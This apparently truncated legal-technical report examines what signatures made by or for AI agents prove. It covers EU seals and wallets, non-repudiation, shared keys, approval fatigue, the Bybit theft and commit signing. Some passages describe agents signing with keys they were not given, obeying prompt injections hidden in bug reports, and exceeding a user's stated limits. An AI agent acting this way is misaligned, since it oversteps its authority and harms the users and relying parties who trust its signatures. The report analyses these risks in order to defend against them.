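*Know Your Contract* (Vaziry, Wronka and colleagues, 2026) applies seals to payments between AI agents. Each agent pays through a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, whose address normally reveals nothing about its owner. In the paper's design, the organisation behind the agent seals a record of that address with its qualified key and stores the seal in the contract. Before any payment, the other agent checks the seal against the organisation's certificate and traces the certificate back to the EU's official lists of trust service providers.

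Vaziry and colleagues go too far when they write that this "unambiguously establishes" which legal entity is responsible for the smart contract. The law presumes that the sealed record is intact and came from the organisation, which is good evidence of who is behind the address. The seal does not show that the organisation approved a particular payment, since the organisation seals the address once and the agent may make thousands of payments afterwards. Nor does it show that the organisation must bear the loss if the agent pays the wrong party.

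Anna cannot create a seal for her shopping agent because she is not a legal person, and neither can a freelancer without a company. The company hosting her agent could put its own seal on the agent's messages, but this would show which service they came from, not whether Anna wanted to buy anything.

Some acts also require an individual's signature. eIDAS leaves such requirements of form to other law. If national law requires a guarantor to sign by hand, a qualified signature has the equivalent effect, but eIDAS does not give a qualified seal that effect. A company might therefore need a director to sign personally, even if it has a good sealing system.

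A seal also doesn't show what the agent was allowed to do. The same key can seal an order for €20 or €2 million, and the seal looks the same whether an AI agent, a clerk or a simple script triggered it. A seller who needs to know the agent's spending limit has to get it from a separate credential.

### Extending the EU's wallets to agents

The EU is about to make qualified signatures much easier to obtain. Every member state must offer a European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for proving identity and signing documents. Germany's version, "d-you", is due on 2 January 2027, and 170 companies are preparing for it, according to Bitkom's *Am 2. Januar kommt in Deutschland „d-you“* (2026). Under the amended eIDAS articles, reproduced online in the *European Digital ID Framework*, wallets must offer individuals free qualified signatures by default, though states may limit this to non-professional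 use.

Viky Manaila is president of the Cloud Signature Consortium, an industry group whose specifications wallet-signing applications must follow. In Biometric Update's *Cloud Signature Consortium sees decade of work reflected in EUDI Wallet rollout*, she says that wallet users will get a certificate on the spot when they need to sign something, without the cumbersome identity check that used to come first. This makes signing easier for people, and it would do the same for an agent with access to their phones.

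But the wallet rules were not written for agents. A wallet's user must be a natural or legal person, or a natural person who represents someone else. The user must also be able to share identity data under "sole control", so giving an agent unrestricted use of the wallet raises the same problem as giving it the PIN for a remote signing service.

*Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, a position paper that WE BUILD published in February 2026, proposes extending the EU's identity framework to agents that act for people, businesses and public bodies. Its signatories include managers at Google, Visa Europe, Ericsson and Bosch. WE BUILD is a consortium of nearly 200 partners that runs one of the EU's large-scale wallet pilots, according to Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and business wallets*.

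WE BUILD gives the example of an agent instructed to buy a particular model of shoe in size 37 for up to €100. The EU's tools could confirm who owns the payment credential, link the agent to that person and establish that the merchant is genuine. The merchant's agent could then check the buyer's agent, and merchants would have less reason to block agents as suspected bots. WE BUILD asks the EU to bring the interested parties together to form a strategy, and asks standards bodies to work on connecting wallets with agents. It wants pilots first, and regulation "only where strictly necessary".

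The paper also suggests that people sign content with their wallets to prove that a human is behind it, even if AI helped create it. This is hard to reconcile with the main proposal, because if agents can produce the same wallet signatures as people, such a signature no longer proves that a human was involved. The two ideas are compatible only if agents' signatures can be told apart from people's.

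The shoe example suggests how to keep them apart. Anna could read and sign the instruction herself, including its size and price limit. The agent would then show the merchant her signed instruction along with its own credential, and nothing it did later would need to count as her signature. WE BUILD seems to be moving toward this approach when it calls for "cryptographically provable intent and mandates", though it does not discuss sole control.

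Existing law may provide a basis for such a credential. eIDAS provides for electronic attestations of attributes, and its definition of an attribute includes a "right or permission" of a person "or of an object". An AI agent might count as an object, in which case a trust service provider could attest what the agent is permitted to do without treating it as a person.

Manaila expects agents to go further and "sign low-risk documents like terms and conditions". She adds that the next challenge is establishing how agents can be identified, authorised and trusted to act for others. Her prediction is plausible in practice, but eIDAS has no exception for low-risk documents, and the sole-control condition is the same for a newsletter subscription as for a mortgage. Standard terms rarely need a qualified signature, so an agent that accepts them with a click does not need to use the person's signing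 key.

This work has not yet produced a European standard for agents' identities. In The Paypers' *Closing the AI agent identity gap*, the SIROS Foundation, which helped write the WE BUILD paper, was asked which European initiatives were leading and replied that "there is really none". According to Izertis' *Agentic commerce and digital identity*, a WE BUILD working group on purchases by agents will report to the European Commission.

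The European Business Wallet, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, may matter more for organisations. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities* reports that companies could use it to sign, timestamp and seal documents. Vaziry and colleagues interpret the proposal as explicitly anticipating digital identities for autonomous technical components such as smart contracts. If they are right, a company could give its agent an identity tied to the company's own, and keep the company's seal for the agent's output. *European business wallets*, an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls for more harmonised rules on mandates and a clear distinction between the business wallet and the personal one. Both would make it easier to tell a company's agent from a person.

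The business wallet is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 9 June 2026. MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026) reported on 10 September that lawmakers had approved an amended draft, which was to be announced to the full Parliament at its next session. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a final text, and they had apparently not announced an agreement by early December 2026.

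## Can a key's owner deny what an agent signed?

Yes, and key owners could do so long before AI agents existed. A valid signature makes it very hard to deny that the key was used, but does little to refute an owner who says they didn't use it themselves. That claim is far more believable when an agent has access to the key. It still may not help the owner, because the law often treats the agent's act as the owner's.

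Engineers have promised a stronger property, called non-repudiation. Lawyers have objected to the word for decades, partly because repudiating a signature means something different to them.

### What engineers mean by non-repudiation

People can still deny an action under the international standards for non-repudiation, despite the name. ISO/IEC's *IT security techniques — Non-repudiation* (2004), a joint text of two international standards bodies, gives the goal of non-repudiation as generating, keeping and verifying evidence about a claimed event or action. ITU (1996), the UN's telecommunications agency, had already listed several ways of doing this, including digital signatures, time stamps and notaries. Under the current ISO standard, *Information security — Non-repudiation*, the parties to a dispute or an adjudicator can use the stored evidence later.

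*Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) quotes an ISO draft that separates proof of who is responsible for approving a message's content from proof of who sent it. The difference hardly matters when one person writes and sends an email. But an agent's signature can be good evidence of which system sent an order without showing whether anybody approved it.

The stronger promise was also written into X.509 certificates. A certificate can carry a set of yes-or-no flags for the permitted uses of its key, and one was called nonRepudiation. Cooper and colleagues explain that it marks a key for signatures that protect against "the signing entity falsely denying some action". Later editions of the X.509 standard renamed the flag contentCommitment. Red Hat's *Standard X.509 v3 Certificate Extension Reference* warns administrators that using the flag is controversial.

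The new name is better because it describes what a signer is supposed to do, which is to commit to the content. But the flag belongs to the certificate, so it applies to every signature made with the key. If a developer lets an agent sign with a flagged key, everything the agent signs is marked as a commitment, whether or not anyone has committed to the content.

### What lawyers mean by it

McCullagh, a lawyer, and Caelli, a professor of data communications, start from the common law, under which people can always repudiate a signature attributed to them. They can say it is a forgery, or admit it is genuine but say the other side got it through fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct (roughly, exploiting a weaker party). *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, adds that the signer may have been drunk, under age, under duress or mistaken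 about the facts. Cryptography cannot rule out any of these.

The common law also requires whoever relies on a signature to prove that it is genuine once the supposed signer denies it. In a civil case, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. For a paper signature, a witness to the signing makes this much easier to prove.

McCullagh and Caelli argue that the technical sense of non-repudiation reverses this rule. They quote a security handbook's definition of an authentication that "can not subsequently be refuted", and an Australian government expert group's view that cryptography "prevents" people from denying what they did. Under such definitions, a key's owner must prove that they did not sign, or is not even allowed to try. McCullagh and Caelli call this wrong because checking a signature happens after the signing and shows only that the key was used. A malicious program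 could copy the key from a home computer, send it to a thief and then delete itself, leaving the owner to prove that they did not sign after the evidence was gone.

Their main legal criticism is of article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which they read as making the alleged signer prove forgery. That reading is slightly off, because the article lets a recipient treat a message as the named sender's if the recipient properly applied a checking procedure that the sender had agreed to, or if the message came from a person whose relationship with the sender gave them access to the sender's way of identifying messages. The sender can end the recipient's protection by giving notice. Within those limits, the rule is harsher than shifting the burden of proof, because even a sender who proves that somebody else sent the message can still lose.

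Ed Gerck replied on a cryptography mailing list. McCullagh and Caelli had concluded that the only secure option was a trusted computing system, one that evaluators have checked closely enough to show that it signs only what it should. Gerck called this a tautology, and added that nobody can buy such systems ready-made and that paper was never a gold standard for security. He also argued that parties without a trusted system could get evidence from another system, such as a time stamp. McCullagh answered that he doubted Gerck had understood the article, and left the discussion.

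Gerck's objections weaken the proposed remedy, a trusted signing system, more than the complaint about burden of proof, which he barely addressed. His point about other evidence holds up well, and it matters more now that owners let agents sign. A trusted signing system would have protected an owner against a thief's program, but even if it worked perfectly, it would not stop an agent that the owner has allowed to sign, or settle who made a given signature.

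Others defended non-repudiation by claiming less for it. Broiles (2001), in *non-repudiation, was Re*, complained that its supporters could not say whether it belonged to contract law, evidence or procedure. A correspondent replied that it was a commercial and cryptographic concept, not a legal one, and linked it to chargebacks (the reversal of card payments). A contributor to *crypto flaw in secure mail standards*, a related mailing-list thread, called it a security service useful to lawyers in a dispute. This view is close to the ISO position and withstands McCullagh and Caelli's criticism, but it lacks the promise that made the term attractive.

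### Who has to prove what

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 presumed that the person named in a certificate intended to be bound by documents signed under an approved system, according to a Slaw column. Critics pointed out that many people could not tell whether their computers were working properly and might lose control of them. Utah later repealed the act in favour of a more flexible one. When the column was published, Canada still presumed that the apparent signer of a document with a "secure electronic signature" had signed it.

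UETA's rule matches McCullagh and Caelli's position. A security procedure, such as checking a digital signature, can help to prove whose act a record was, but the official comments explain that using one creates no presumption. The procedure is one kind of evidence among others, and a stronger one deserves more weight. The seller of the $4,000 of machine capacity would therefore have to persuade a court that the order was the developer's act, even if its digital signature was valid.

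This is less of a burden than it sounds, because an act by the developer's electronic agent will probably be enough, and a contract between the two sides can change the default.

### Using a key and intending the result

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, divides the technical concept of non-repudiation in two. Key-holder non-repudiation is proof that the holder of a private key produced a signature, which the review considers reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a human understood and intended the particular effect. The review calls this an open problem, because a model's probabilistic reasoning comes between the task a person approves and the action an agent takes, and that reasoning leaves no cryptographic record.

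The first term slightly overstates what the technology can show, since the "holder" need not be the key's owner. But the distinction is useful because it explains why adding signatures doesn't help. Surapani and colleagues describe a protocol, HDP, that records the human's authorisation when a session begins and has each agent sign a record of its step. Anyone can check the whole chain later. The chain could show that the developer started the session and which agents took part, even if the developer had no idea that one of them would spend $4,000.

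They conclude that more cryptography cannot close this gap, but they see two other ways to close it. A human could approve each consequential action, or formal methods could prove that the action falls within the original instruction. Such a proof would need an instruction with exact limits. A program can check that an order is below $500, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that an action falls within an instruction as vague as "fix the library".

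A handwritten signature has never proved intent in this strong sense either, since courts hold people to leases they signed without reading. But it does show that a person chose to sign that particular document, which an agent's signature does not show.

### Four ways to deny a signature

Suppose a client is paying the developer to repair the software library, and a commit signed with the developer's key turns out to add a package that sends users' passwords to a stranger. The client has the commit and a log of every signature's time, key and digest, and nobody disputes that the log is intact. The developer could respond in at least four ways.

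A developer might deny responsibility by saying, "The agent used my key without my knowledge." The log proves that the key signed the commit, say at 3.12 in the morning, but not what requested the signature, although the hour makes the developer's claim more believable. The claim could be true in two ways. If the developer set the agent up to sign commits and merely didn't know about this one, they are still conceding that they authorised it to sign, which is what matters most to the client. If the agent found the key in a file and used it unasked, the developer never authorised it to sign at all. The log would be identical in both cases. The agent's settings would show which one happened, but they are on the developer's computer, so the client may need a court to order their disclosure.

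A key's owner might say that someone else's text steered the agent. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a bug report, and the agent might read it and obey. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a way around authorisation, in which the agent follows outside content using the authority of the person it works for. The signature is still valid because the agent signed in the usual way with a key it was allowed to use, and it would be valid even if the agent had its own key.

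To test this denial, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read before it signed. Finding the hidden instruction in that record would show that the agent was exposed to it, but wouldn't prove that it caused the change, since the same model can respond differently to the same text. The closest equivalent for a handwritten signature is one obtained by fraud, and it would matter a great deal who committed the fraud. The developer has an excellent defence if the client planted the text, but a much weaker one if a stranger did and the client has already paid in good faith.

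A developer may claim that the agent went beyond its instructions. A signature log records what the agent signed, but not what the developer told it to do. Cryptography can help if the developer signed and time-stamped the instructions beforehand. If they included "add no new packages" and the commit adds one, anyone can see that the agent broke them, and the time stamp makes it hard to accuse the developer of inventing the limit afterwards. An instruction like "fix the bug" gives people little to compare the commit with. Even a clear breach might not help the developer in a dispute with a client who never saw the limit.

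The developer might say that the agent made a mistake, perhaps by confusing the malicious package with a popular one of nearly the same name. The signature shows that nobody altered the commit after the agent signed it, but not whether the agent erred or followed an attacker's instructions, because it would be valid either way. This denial concedes the most, since it admits that the agent was the developer's and was doing the developer's work. Mistake of fact is on Slaw's list of grounds for repudiation, but it is awkward to apply when the developer had no belief about the package.

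### What sharing a key does to the evidence

The first denial becomes more believable the more the agent signs. Suppose the developer and the agent share a key and make 200 signatures a week with it, 180 of them by the agent. All 200 are valid, so checking one doesn't show which of them made it. If a valid signature is all the client has, the chance that the developer personally made it is 20 in 200, or 10%. Before the agent arrived, it was close to 100%. This chance falls below one half once the agent signs more often than the developer.

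Other evidence, such as the time of signing, can change this figure. Suppose the developer signs only during a 40-hour working week, while the agent signs at a steady rate through all 168 hours. The agent then makes about 43 signatures during working hours (180 × 40 ÷ 168), alongside the developer's 20. The chance that the developer made a particular signature is therefore 20 in 63, or about 32%, during working hours, and zero at other times, such as 3.12 in the morning.

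Separate keys help far more. If the developer's key makes only the developer's 20 signatures a week and the agent has its own key for the other 180, a valid signature shows which of them signed. Separation helps even when it is imperfect. If the agent gets hold of the developer's key and uses it for 2 of its 180 signatures, the developer still made 20 of that key's 22 signatures, so the chance that the developer made any given one is 91%.

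These percentages measure whether the developer *personally* signed, which a court often does not need to know. If the agent counts as the developer's tool, a court may attribute all 200 signatures to the developer regardless of the 10%. The 10% matters when the developer's own act or knowledge is at issue, for instance when a company's rules require the developer to have read the code before signing it, or when a prosecutor alleges that the developer added the malicious package deliberately.

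Separate keys also create a problem for whoever relies on the signatures. The developer can no longer plausibly blame the agent for much of what the personal key signed, but can now deny that the agent using the other key is theirs. Someone has to record whose agent it is, in a form the client can check.

Many organisations apparently don't keep such a record everywhere they use agents. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. This estimate is too pessimistic, because an organisation that can trace its agents' actions in nine out of ten environments would still fall outside the 28%.

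### What NIST recommends

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues treated non-repudiation and the link back to a human's authorisation as a single question. They proposed starting with agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control more, and possibly adding agents from untrusted outside sources later. The project could therefore help a company track its own agents, but at first it would offer little help to a seller who receives an order from a stranger's agent.

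NIST has since taken a firmer position on shared credentials. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", whether between humans or with agents. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all linked to the identity of the person or system that operates it. This would deal with both the "that isn't my agent" problem and the 10% problem, if outsiders can verify that link.

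The post singles out the arrangement in this example, where the agent runs on the developer's own computer under the developer's own account. This is convenient, and many developers prefer it, but the agent can then impersonate its user and do nearly anything the user can do, which the post says "undermines non-repudiation". It suggests confining a local agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with limited access to everything else. If the developer's signing key stays outside the sandbox, the agent has to sign with its own key.

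Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about static API keys and bearer tokens, which are strings that give anyone who has them access to an online service. A record of their use is therefore even weaker evidence than a signature. Some newer protocols also require the sender to prove possession of a private key, so a stolen token alone is not enough. NIST finished its wider guidance on protecting tokens in September (NIST, 2026).

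Industry seems to agree that agents should have separate identities. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to another NIST request, on agent security more generally. A large group of respondents, including Okta and Cloudflare, wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, with limited permissions and very fast revocation. Several of these companies sell identity or security services, so they have a commercial interest in this recommendation, but it is also supported by the fact that a signature made with a shared key doesn't show which holder of the key made it.

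Consumers are harder to help because a shop has no control over how its customers identify their agents, and it may be unable to tell an agent from a person when a customer has given the agent a password. According to Fisher and Galluzzo, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, is looking at agent credentials that would be bound to users' identities, but the work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

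All this advice improves key-holder non-repudiation, but it doesn't answer NIST's own question about binding an agent's action to a human's authorisation, at least when the human never considered that action. Asking the human to approve each action could help, but Fisher and Galluzzo caution that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

NIST is still working on the question. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has released a summary of the comments and accepts new ones on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence and replaces the "AI" of the original title). A second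 post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. Galluzzo's announcement still described the demonstration of how to identify and authorise agents as "planned".

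## Does human approval make the signature a human act?

Human approval makes the decision to sign a human one, which settles some legal questions, but it is weak evidence that the person knew what the key would sign. Suppose the agent had stopped before placing the $4,000 order and the developer had clicked "approve". A person would then have meant to sign that order, which would remove most of the doubt about intent under UETA. It would hardly matter if the developer had skipped the terms, because courts hold people to contracts they signed without reading.

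The seller might want to infer more, for instance that the developer saw the price. That depends on whether the screen showed what the key then signed and whether the developer looked at it.

### What you see is what you sign

Engineers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the display match the signed data. This is hard to guarantee because the signature is computed from bytes, while the person reads a program's rendering of them. An ordinary signature provides no evidence that the rendering was accurate.

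The thesis *Enhancing End User Security* points out that a document with dynamic content can look different to a later reader while its signature stays valid. This can happen without an attacker if, for example, a contract contains a field that calculates a deadline from the current date. The signer would see 1 March and a judge might see 1 June, though nobody had changed the file.

Malicious software can cause the same mismatch on purpose, as Ellison and Schneier warned. A smart card protects the key but usually has no screen of its own. Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang addressed this with an online verification server, a substitution table and a one-time pad (a list of secret random values for single use). The user's machine could then get a signature on the wrong data only by colluding with the server. They admitted that the method was "slightly awkward", and few people seem likely to use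 it to buy machine time.

Agents add a new difficulty because they often write the description that the user approves. Signing with a phone doesn't necessarily help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that a passkey, a login key kept on the user's device, signs data that the device does not display. The claim that the user saw the content holds only if the software that drew the screen displayed it accurately.

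Even an accurate display may not show people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 31 of them involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it approves everything inside the script.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit with valid signatures from Bybit's own authorised signers. The money was in a wallet controlled by a smart contract, which would act only if at least three signers approved. Bybit prepared its transactions on a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The theft went roughly like this:

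1. Earlier that month, the attackers tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer and took over the developer's computer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they stole temporary access keys to the company's cloud account, which let them bypass its multi-factor login, and they worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid notice.
2. By 19 February they had altered the website's code, as an archived copy cited in Elastic's *Bit ByBit* shows. The site still worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers.
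3. On 21 February the signers opened what looked like a routine internal transfer. When a signer approved it, the altered page sent a different transaction to be signed.
4. The page then put the original details back, so that the next signer would also see the expected transfer.
5. The attackers submitted the signed transaction. The smart contract checked the signatures, found them valid and handed control of the wallet to the attackers, who emptied it.
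6. Two minutes after the attack, the malicious code was gone from the website, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to Safe{Wallet}'s cloud infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's own. Safe's preliminary report also attributed the attack to a developer's laptop.

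The account of what the signers saw is partly a reconstruction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) conclude in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the website probably showed the intended transfer. The signers' hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys, would have shown either the real transaction in a form that few people can read or a request to sign without seeing the details. The most important difference from a normal transfer was a single field, set to 1 instead of 0. In January, Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with that field set to 1, so even a signer who noticed the value could have approved the transaction.

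An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* faults the signers for approving without checking the full details on the device. The criticism is fair, but the device would have shown those details as long strings of letters and digits. Requiring three signers didn't help much either, because all three relied on the same website.

The signatures proved that the right keys had signed the thieves' transaction, but nobody had consented to it. Under contract law, someone whom a fraudster deceives about what a document *is*, and who had no reasonable chance to find out, often isn't bound by signing it, but the smart contract had no such exception.

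### How closely people look

A skilled attacker targeted the Bybit signers specifically, but a more ordinary problem for an agent's user is the number of requests, which might reach forty in an afternoon. In its post, NIST compares this with attacks in which a thief sends login notifications to someone's phone until they give in and accept one. NIST warns that once users approve by reflex, human approval "undermines the non-repudiation and accountability it was meant to provide".

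Three studies mixed bad requests with good ones and counted how many people approved the bad ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited volunteers through social media. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested Americans from outside the software industry. The table gives the results for people who saw an ordinary prompt for each action.

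| Study | Approvers | Bad requests | Share approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command in a coding session | 86% | – |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests broke the user's stated limits | 55% | 16 seconds (median) |
| Yan | 34 people | 7 of 18 actions went beyond the task | 40% | About 8 seconds (mean) |

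Anthropic's test gives the most direct evidence of fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers might also have looked harder if their own projects had been at risk.

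Yan's participants were quick, but they did not approve everything. When asked about each action, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some of these approvals may have been real choices, since a person can welcome an action they never asked for.

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents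 or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve this way, perhaps because they use agents for more things.

An approval is still some evidence that a request is within the user's limits. Suppose 10% of an agent's requests break those limits. With the ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 92% of the good requests and 55% of the bad ones, so about 6% of approved requests would be bad. At the approval rate of Anthropic's testers, and assuming they approved every safe command, the figure would be nearly 9%. A relying party who learned that a human had approved the request would then know little more than the original 10% rate.

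### Signing unread by hand

People were producing signatures like this in bulk long before they had AI agents. In many US states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home must go to court, and usually files an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims to know the facts of the debt. In testimony that came to light in 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, said he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking most of their contents. At 160 working hours a month, that is about one a minute. The practice became known as robo-signing, and other large mortgage companies had done it too.

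Stephan's signatures were genuine, and if he had been signing contracts for his employer, the contracts would probably have been binding. But whoever signs an affidavit swears to know the facts. Stephan didn't know them, so his affidavits misled the courts. In one Maine case, a judge threw out a ruling that rested on his affidavit and ordered the lender to pay the homeowner's legal costs. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. The settlement required affidavit signers to have personal knowledge of the contents. Homeowners generally still owed their debts, and lenders could file again with proper paperwork.

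The value of a signature on something the signer hasn't read depends on what the signer asserts by signing. A developer who approves a $4,000 order without reading it still agrees to buy. But if the developer's company treats a signature on a commit as a statement that the signer has reviewed the change, approving the commit without reading it makes that statement false, even though the developer personally clicked the button.

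### Making approval worth more

One remedy is to ask users to approve only consequential acts. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Since August 2026, an automated check has decided on most actions by default in new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether users pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer of them. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands. Yan let one group set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about whole categories of action, which cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. That group approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about everything.

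Deciding which acts are consequential is also hard. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a filter that checks each action separately would probably allow the request.

If the relying party knows that the agent asks its user for approval before every purchase, it can infer from a signed order that a person approved that particular purchase. When the agent signs for a routine act without asking, the relying party can infer only that the user allowed the agent to perform acts of that kind.

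A person could also approve a plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though some of those rejections may just be requests for a better plan. An approved plan is evidence that the user knew what the agent was going to do and wanted it done. It doesn't show that the user knew the wording of the commit or the seller's terms. If the plan was to "rent up to $500 of machine time", it would be good evidence that nobody had approved a $4,000 order, provided the seller could see the plan.

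The best protection against a false display is to show the exact content on a separate device. *2FE* (2020) describes a wallet in which the user checks the message on two devices before signing. If at least one device is uncompromised, the result is either an error or a signature on the right message. Bybit's hardware wallets could have provided similar protection if people had been able to read what they displayed. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) tested a display that translates wallet requests into plain language. Their 128 participants identified risky signatures more accurately with it than with a standard wallet.

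Better displays helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers too. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the ordinary prompt to 33% when people also saw the user's original limits and a full log of the agent's steps. The rate was 24% when the display tied the relevant steps together in one statement, though the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. People took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

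When a trusted device shows the content and then signs it, a relying party can infer that the approver had this exact content available and chose to go ahead. The relying party cannot know whether the approver read it, but the inference that they did is strong for an order that fits on one screen and much weaker for a commit that changes 3,000 lines.

The remaining remedy is to keep a record of what the approver saw. The signing system could sign a digest of the displayed text along with the order, and add the times when the text appeared and the person approved it. A relying party could later compare the text with the order, though this wouldn't prevent a bad approval. Users could also use the record to show that the screen had misled them. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest what an agent has done with their authority, which is difficult if nobody knows what they agreed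 to.

Few systems keep such records today. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and found that none produces an approval record a third party can verify. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they log or audit their agents' actions.

A record is also only as reliable as the program that makes it. Safe{Wallet}'s altered page put the original transaction back after each signature, so a log made by that page would have shown three people approving an ordinary transfer. The component that records the display therefore has to be separate from the one that draws it, and inaccessible to the agent. Reliable timings may count against the approver. A developer who approved 200 commits at two seconds each would find it very hard to argue that they had reviewed them.

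## What does a signature on agent-written code vouch for?

A valid signature on a commit shows that a key was used to sign one particular state of the code and its description. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, that key often belongs to GitHub itself. The signature doesn't show that anybody read the change or had the right to contribute it. Open-source projects that want a person to answer for those things usually ask for a line of text, which can be written without a key. The Linux kernel project forbids AI agents from adding this line.

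### Four marks on a commit

Git, the program that most software projects use to track changes, stores each commit as a small record. It points to a snapshot of all the project's files and to the previous commit, and it includes a message describing the change. Four marks on the record can seem to identify somebody:

| Mark | Intended meaning | What it takes to add one |
|---|---|---|
| Author field | This person wrote the change | Typing a name and email address into Git's settings |
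| Committer field | This person added the change to the project's history | The same |
| Cryptographic signature | The holder of this key signed the record | The private key |
| "Signed-off-by" line | This person certifies the right to submit the change | Typing a line in the message |

A commit's author and committer differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that a stranger sent by email. Git checks neither name. According to ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, GitHub looks up the commit's email address and displays whichever account matches, so a commit can appear under the account of someone who had nothing to do with it.

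The signature covers the whole commit record, including the author's name, the committer's name and the message. Changing the author's name afterwards invalidates the signature, but the key's owner can sign a commit that names somebody else as the author.

The "Signed-off-by" line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the Linux kernel's developers introduced in 2004 and many other projects have adopted. Whoever adds the line certifies one of three things: that they wrote the change, at least in part, and may submit it under the project's licence; that it builds on earlier open-source work whose licence allows this; or that they received it from someone else who certified it, and have not modified it. The certificate is about copyright and does not cover whether the code works or whether anyone has reviewed it.

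Anyone can type the line. It provides no cryptographic proof of identity, as Morrison (2026) points out in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, a proposal for better labels on commits. But American law defines a signature by intent, so the line resembles a legal signature more closely than the cryptographic value does, at least when a person types it to certify something. Git can add both the line and the cryptographic value automatically, so an agent with access to the developer's key and settings can produce them.

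### What GitHub's "Verified" badge checks

For the two most common kinds of key, GitHub checks the signature against the public keys that users have added to their accounts, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. If the signature is valid, GitHub gives the commit a "Verified" badge.

The badge doesn't mean that the named author agreed to the commit. GitHub acknowledges this in an optional setting called vigilant mode, which is off by default. If the author has turned it on and somebody else committed the change, the badge reads "Partially verified", because the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author".

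GitHub also records the result of its check when the commit arrives, and doesn't repeat the check later. If a developer revokes a signing key because an agent leaked it, every commit that GitHub had already verified with that key keeps its badge, including any that a thief made.

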